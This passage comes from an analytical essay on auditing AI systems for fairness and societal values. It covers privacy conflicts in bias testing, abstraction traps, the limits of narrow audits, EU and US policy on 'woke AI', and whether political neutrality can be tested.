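Privacy and fairness conflict whenever an auditor needs data on ethnicity, even though they are not opposites on the circle. Suppose 800 people from an ethnic majority and 200 from a minority apply for a job, and all of them let the employer record their ethnicity. The tool invites 400 of the majority (50%) and 70 of the minority (35%), an impact ratio of 0.70. Then 40 of the rejected minority applicants ask the employer to erase their data, as the privacy criterion allows. The records now show invitations for 70 of 160 minority applicants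 (44%). These erasures raise the ratio to 0.88, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

The employer can avoid this by adding each decision to an anonymous total as soon as it is made. Erasing someone's file would then leave the total unchanged. But totals for very small groups are not really anonymous. If a table shows that the tool rejected the only Roma applicant, anyone who knows who that applicant was learns the result.

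Auditors can protect people's privacy by leaving small groups out or by adding random noise to the published figures. If they leave a group out, nobody checks whether the system discriminates against it. Noise distorts the results most for small groups. An error of two people changes the selection rate by 0.1 percentage points in a group of 2,000 but by ten points in a group of 20. Both methods therefore give the least protection against discrimination to the smallest groups, whose privacy is most at risk.

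A third party could hold the data instead. In the student grant case, the Dutch statistics office supplied figures for whole groups. This works well where such an office already has the records, but some people would object to the state keeping any register of ethnic origins.

Appealing to fundamental rights does not resolve the question, because European law protects people from discrimination and also protects their personal data, which bias testing may need to use. The AI Act's exception for bias testing covers only strictly necessary data, so someone still has to judge what is necessary in each case.

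### The abstraction traps

Programmers often use abstraction, treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it, to reuse code and manage complicated problems. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that abstraction fails for fairness, which is a property of a whole social system such as a court or a workplace. They describe five "abstraction traps", most of which they illustrate with software that advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial.

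The *framing trap* is leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome. A developer might guarantee equal treatment if courts use certain cut-offs, but judges do not always follow the software's advice. Suppose it recommends jail for 30% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants. If judges release a tenth of the Black defendants and a quarter of the white defendants it recommends jailing, but otherwise follow its advice, they will jail 27% of all Black defendants and 22.5% of all white defendants.

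The *portability trap* is moving a tool to a setting it does not suit. Selbst and colleagues compare this to French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share and pay for electricity. Similarly, a tool designed for one court may not suit another, because local concerns about fairness differ.

The *formalism trap* is the mistake of treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. An employer may lawfully dismiss someone for poor work but not for being a woman, and a measure of outcomes would count both dismissals the same way. People also disagree about what fairness means and change their minds over time, while a formula in software stays the same until someone rewrites it.

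The *ripple effect trap* is to ignore how a tool changes the people who use it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous. If the score measures how dangerous someone is, judges may also come to see sentencing mainly as a way to confine dangerous people, and give less weight to rehabilitation.

The *solutionism trap* is assuming that technology is the answer. Developers who begin with a model and gradually account for more of its social setting may never ask whether anyone should have built it.

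An auditor can address most of these problems. Following a decision through to its outcome reduces the risk of the framing trap, and retesting the system in each new setting reduces the risk of the portability trap. But comparing groups cannot show whether an organisation should use the system at all.

### Fair systems that nobody should use

A passed fairness audit most clearly fails to show that a system serves society's values when the system harms everyone it is used on. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)), and the ban took effect on 2 December. A nudifier that worked equally well on people of every sex and skin colour would pass an audit for equal accuracy. If it had worked badly on people with darker skin, correcting that disparity would only have increased the number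 of people harmed.

Most disputes are less clear, such as the one over whether Amsterdam should screen welfare applicants with an algorithm at all. For such disputes, Yurrita and colleagues include the "desirability of technology" as a criterion under respect for the public interest. To meet it, an organisation has to justify building the system and consult a wide range of people about whether to build it. An auditor can check whether the organisation did this, but can't certify that its decision was right.

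Selbst and colleagues recommend strongly resisting new technology where the social setting is too complex to model. This is sensible when a mistake could put someone in jail. But they also accept that the human judgments these tools replace can be biased, so refusing to use an algorithm needs justification as much as using one does.

### The defence of narrow audits

A defender of ordinary fairness audits can reply that a limited claim is useful because other people can check it. Suppose an auditor reports that a tool's true positive rates for women and men differed by less than five percentage points among last year's applicants. A second auditor with the same records can confirm or refute this, but might not know how to test a claim that the tool respects human dignity.

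Putting a number on a broad value does not necessarily measure that value. *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing* (Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that covers fairness, explainability, robustness, transparency, bias, sustainability and legal compliance. In one case study, the researchers assessed the truthfulness of more than 16,000 news articles about the war in Ukraine by measuring how similar different outlets' coverage was. They treated an outlet that differed sharply from the rest as possibly untrustworthy. The calculation is repeatable, but it measures agreement rather than truth, so it could give a poor result to an outlet that was alone in reporting a true story and a good one to outlets that all repeated the same mistake.

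Companies can present narrow audits as broad ones. *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance* (Nandi, 2025) describes an audit of HireVue, an interview software company, that covered only its assessments of recent graduates. HireVue's public statement suggested that the auditors had found its products free from bias, and readers could not easily check this because the full report was under a non-disclosure agreement. Selbst and colleagues, who criticise narrow definitions of fairness, also want auditors to make clear which parts of a system a guarantee covers. A narrow audit is therefore defensible if the auditor states its limits and the public can read them.

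Auditors can also make specific claims about values other than fairness. They can check whether applicants can appeal, and whether appeals ever succeed, as easily as they can check an error rate. An organisation can commission several narrow audits of different values, as long as nobody describes the results as proof that the system is good for society.

### Whose values?

The European Union's AI Act is meant to make AI systems respect fundamental rights and the Union's values, and it bans some practices outright for violating them (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues, 2022, *Fairness in Agreement With European Values*). Auditors therefore have a list of rights that a legislature adopted and courts can enforce. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues describe three lasting disagreements that the list doesn't settle: whether to use one standard everywhere or adapt it to each place, whether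 to aim for the greatest total benefit or for equality, and whether to judge a system by its results or by the duties it respects. The Act's main duties for systems such as hiring tools will not apply until December 2027, so it is too early to know how regulators will handle these disagreements.

The US federal government has adopted a rival standard for the language models it buys. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires these models to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers,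 when users asked for pictures.

The order's definition of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex, which a fairness auditor would also look for. But it also includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, which many fairness auditors rely on. A test that swaps Black and white names fits the order well, but a developer who retrains a model because its data reflect systemic racism might find it harder to sell the model to the government. The order does not apply to models that private employers buy, but a developer might prefer to build one model for both markets.

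In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to carry out the order. They must ask sellers for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results. They may also ask for bias test results and details of any change made to comply with another government's rules. A developer that adjusted its model to satisfy European or even Californian law could therefore have to explain this to a federal buyer. Vought's version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI". His guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

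Agencies have since applied the order in different ways. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a new contract clause in autumn 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause drops the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments" and mostly avoids the phrase "unbiased AI principles". It instead requires sellers to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The Pentagon was stricter, telling its buyers on 20 October that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. It also gave them contract templates, which they can adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

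India's approach has relied more on disclosure and voluntary standards. Nandi, who works at an Indian think tank, reports that in 2024 the government issued an advisory requiring companies to label AI-generated content as potentially unreliable. Checking for this label is much easier than checking whether a model is truthful, which is what the American order calls for. Nandi argues that audits can show whether organisations follow principles that many countries share, including transparency, safety, accountability and non-discrimination.

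Countries can share a principle such as non-discrimination and still need different audits. An auditor in India who copied the categories in New York's law would compare women with men and Black applicants with white ones, but would not notice if the tool favoured dominant castes.

### Can an auditor test for neutrality?

Vought's guidance suggests testing a model with pairs of prompts on political topics. An auditor might ask it to argue for a higher minimum wage and then against one, and compare the quality of the two answers. This can reveal whether a model readily helps one side but lectures the other.

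Like paired tests for race, this test works only when both prompts deserve the same treatment. If one side's claim is false, the order's two principles conflict. A model that gave equal weight to historical evidence and Holocaust denial would be even-handed but not truthful. Someone has to decide which questions are matters of opinion, and people with different politics will decide differently.

Averages can also mislead. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 (2026) reports in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* that, in a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive issues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost always gave purely left-leaning arguments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only the right-leaning side. These results suggest that both models lean left. But a developer could bring the average lean to zero by making a model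 argue for the left on half of the issues and for the right on the other half, even though no user would then get a balanced answer.

The government also has trouble enforcing neutrality. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets sellers evaluate their own models and that complaints about biased answers go to the seller. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation told the budget office that xAI's model Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its apparent scepticism about the Holocaust's death toll. When Hickok wrote her article, the administration was expanding its use of Grok.

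The new contract clause partly addresses the complaint about self-evaluation by letting the government test models itself. But the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, so a seller cannot know in advance what its model has to pass. The government may also suspend a model at any time. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, warned that the order would promote censorship, and the open-ended test gives that worry some support. The government has a good reason to avoid software that promotes a party's views to the public, but its audit criterion would be better if it published the prompts or the scoring rules and let outsiders repeat the test.

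### Auditing where a society disagrees

"Societal values" is too vague an audit criterion for an auditor to form an unambiguous opinion. People may agree that a tool should not reject someone for being Black, yet disagree about whether it should make up for bad schools. An auditor who certifies that the tool serves society's values has taken a side, perhaps without telling anyone. Selbst and colleagues argue that building one side's definition into software without an open process violates democratic ideals.

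Auditors could instead check only that a system meets legal minimums. Legislators have the authority to set these, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. But the law may require very little, and it can change with the government, as companies in Colorado found in 2026. A system may also be lawful even though most of the people subject to it would reject it.

Organisations could also document their choices and let people challenge them. A company would publish its criterion, its reasons and the alternatives it rejected, and the auditor would check that the company had kept to what it published. This makes disagreement visible, but it is useful only if a challenge can lead to a change. Under Yurrita and colleagues' criteria for contestability, people need to know who may object, who will review the objection and how the process works, so a company that publishes its reasons but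 ignores every reply does not meet them.

An auditor could also report several metrics without a single verdict. For the tool in the earlier worked example, the auditor would report that error rates were equal but selection rates and precision were not, and readers could apply their own idea of fairness. Combining such results into one score would hide these differences. For example, a system that scored 90 for fairness and 30 for redress would have the same average as one that scored 60 for both, although the difference would matter to a person with no way to appeal.

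These methods work better together. The auditor can give a pass or fail on the legal minimums, check whether the organisation followed its published choices, and report the remaining measurements without a verdict. The report should go to a named regulator or elected body that must respond publicly, so that officials do not neglect it as they did New York's published audits.
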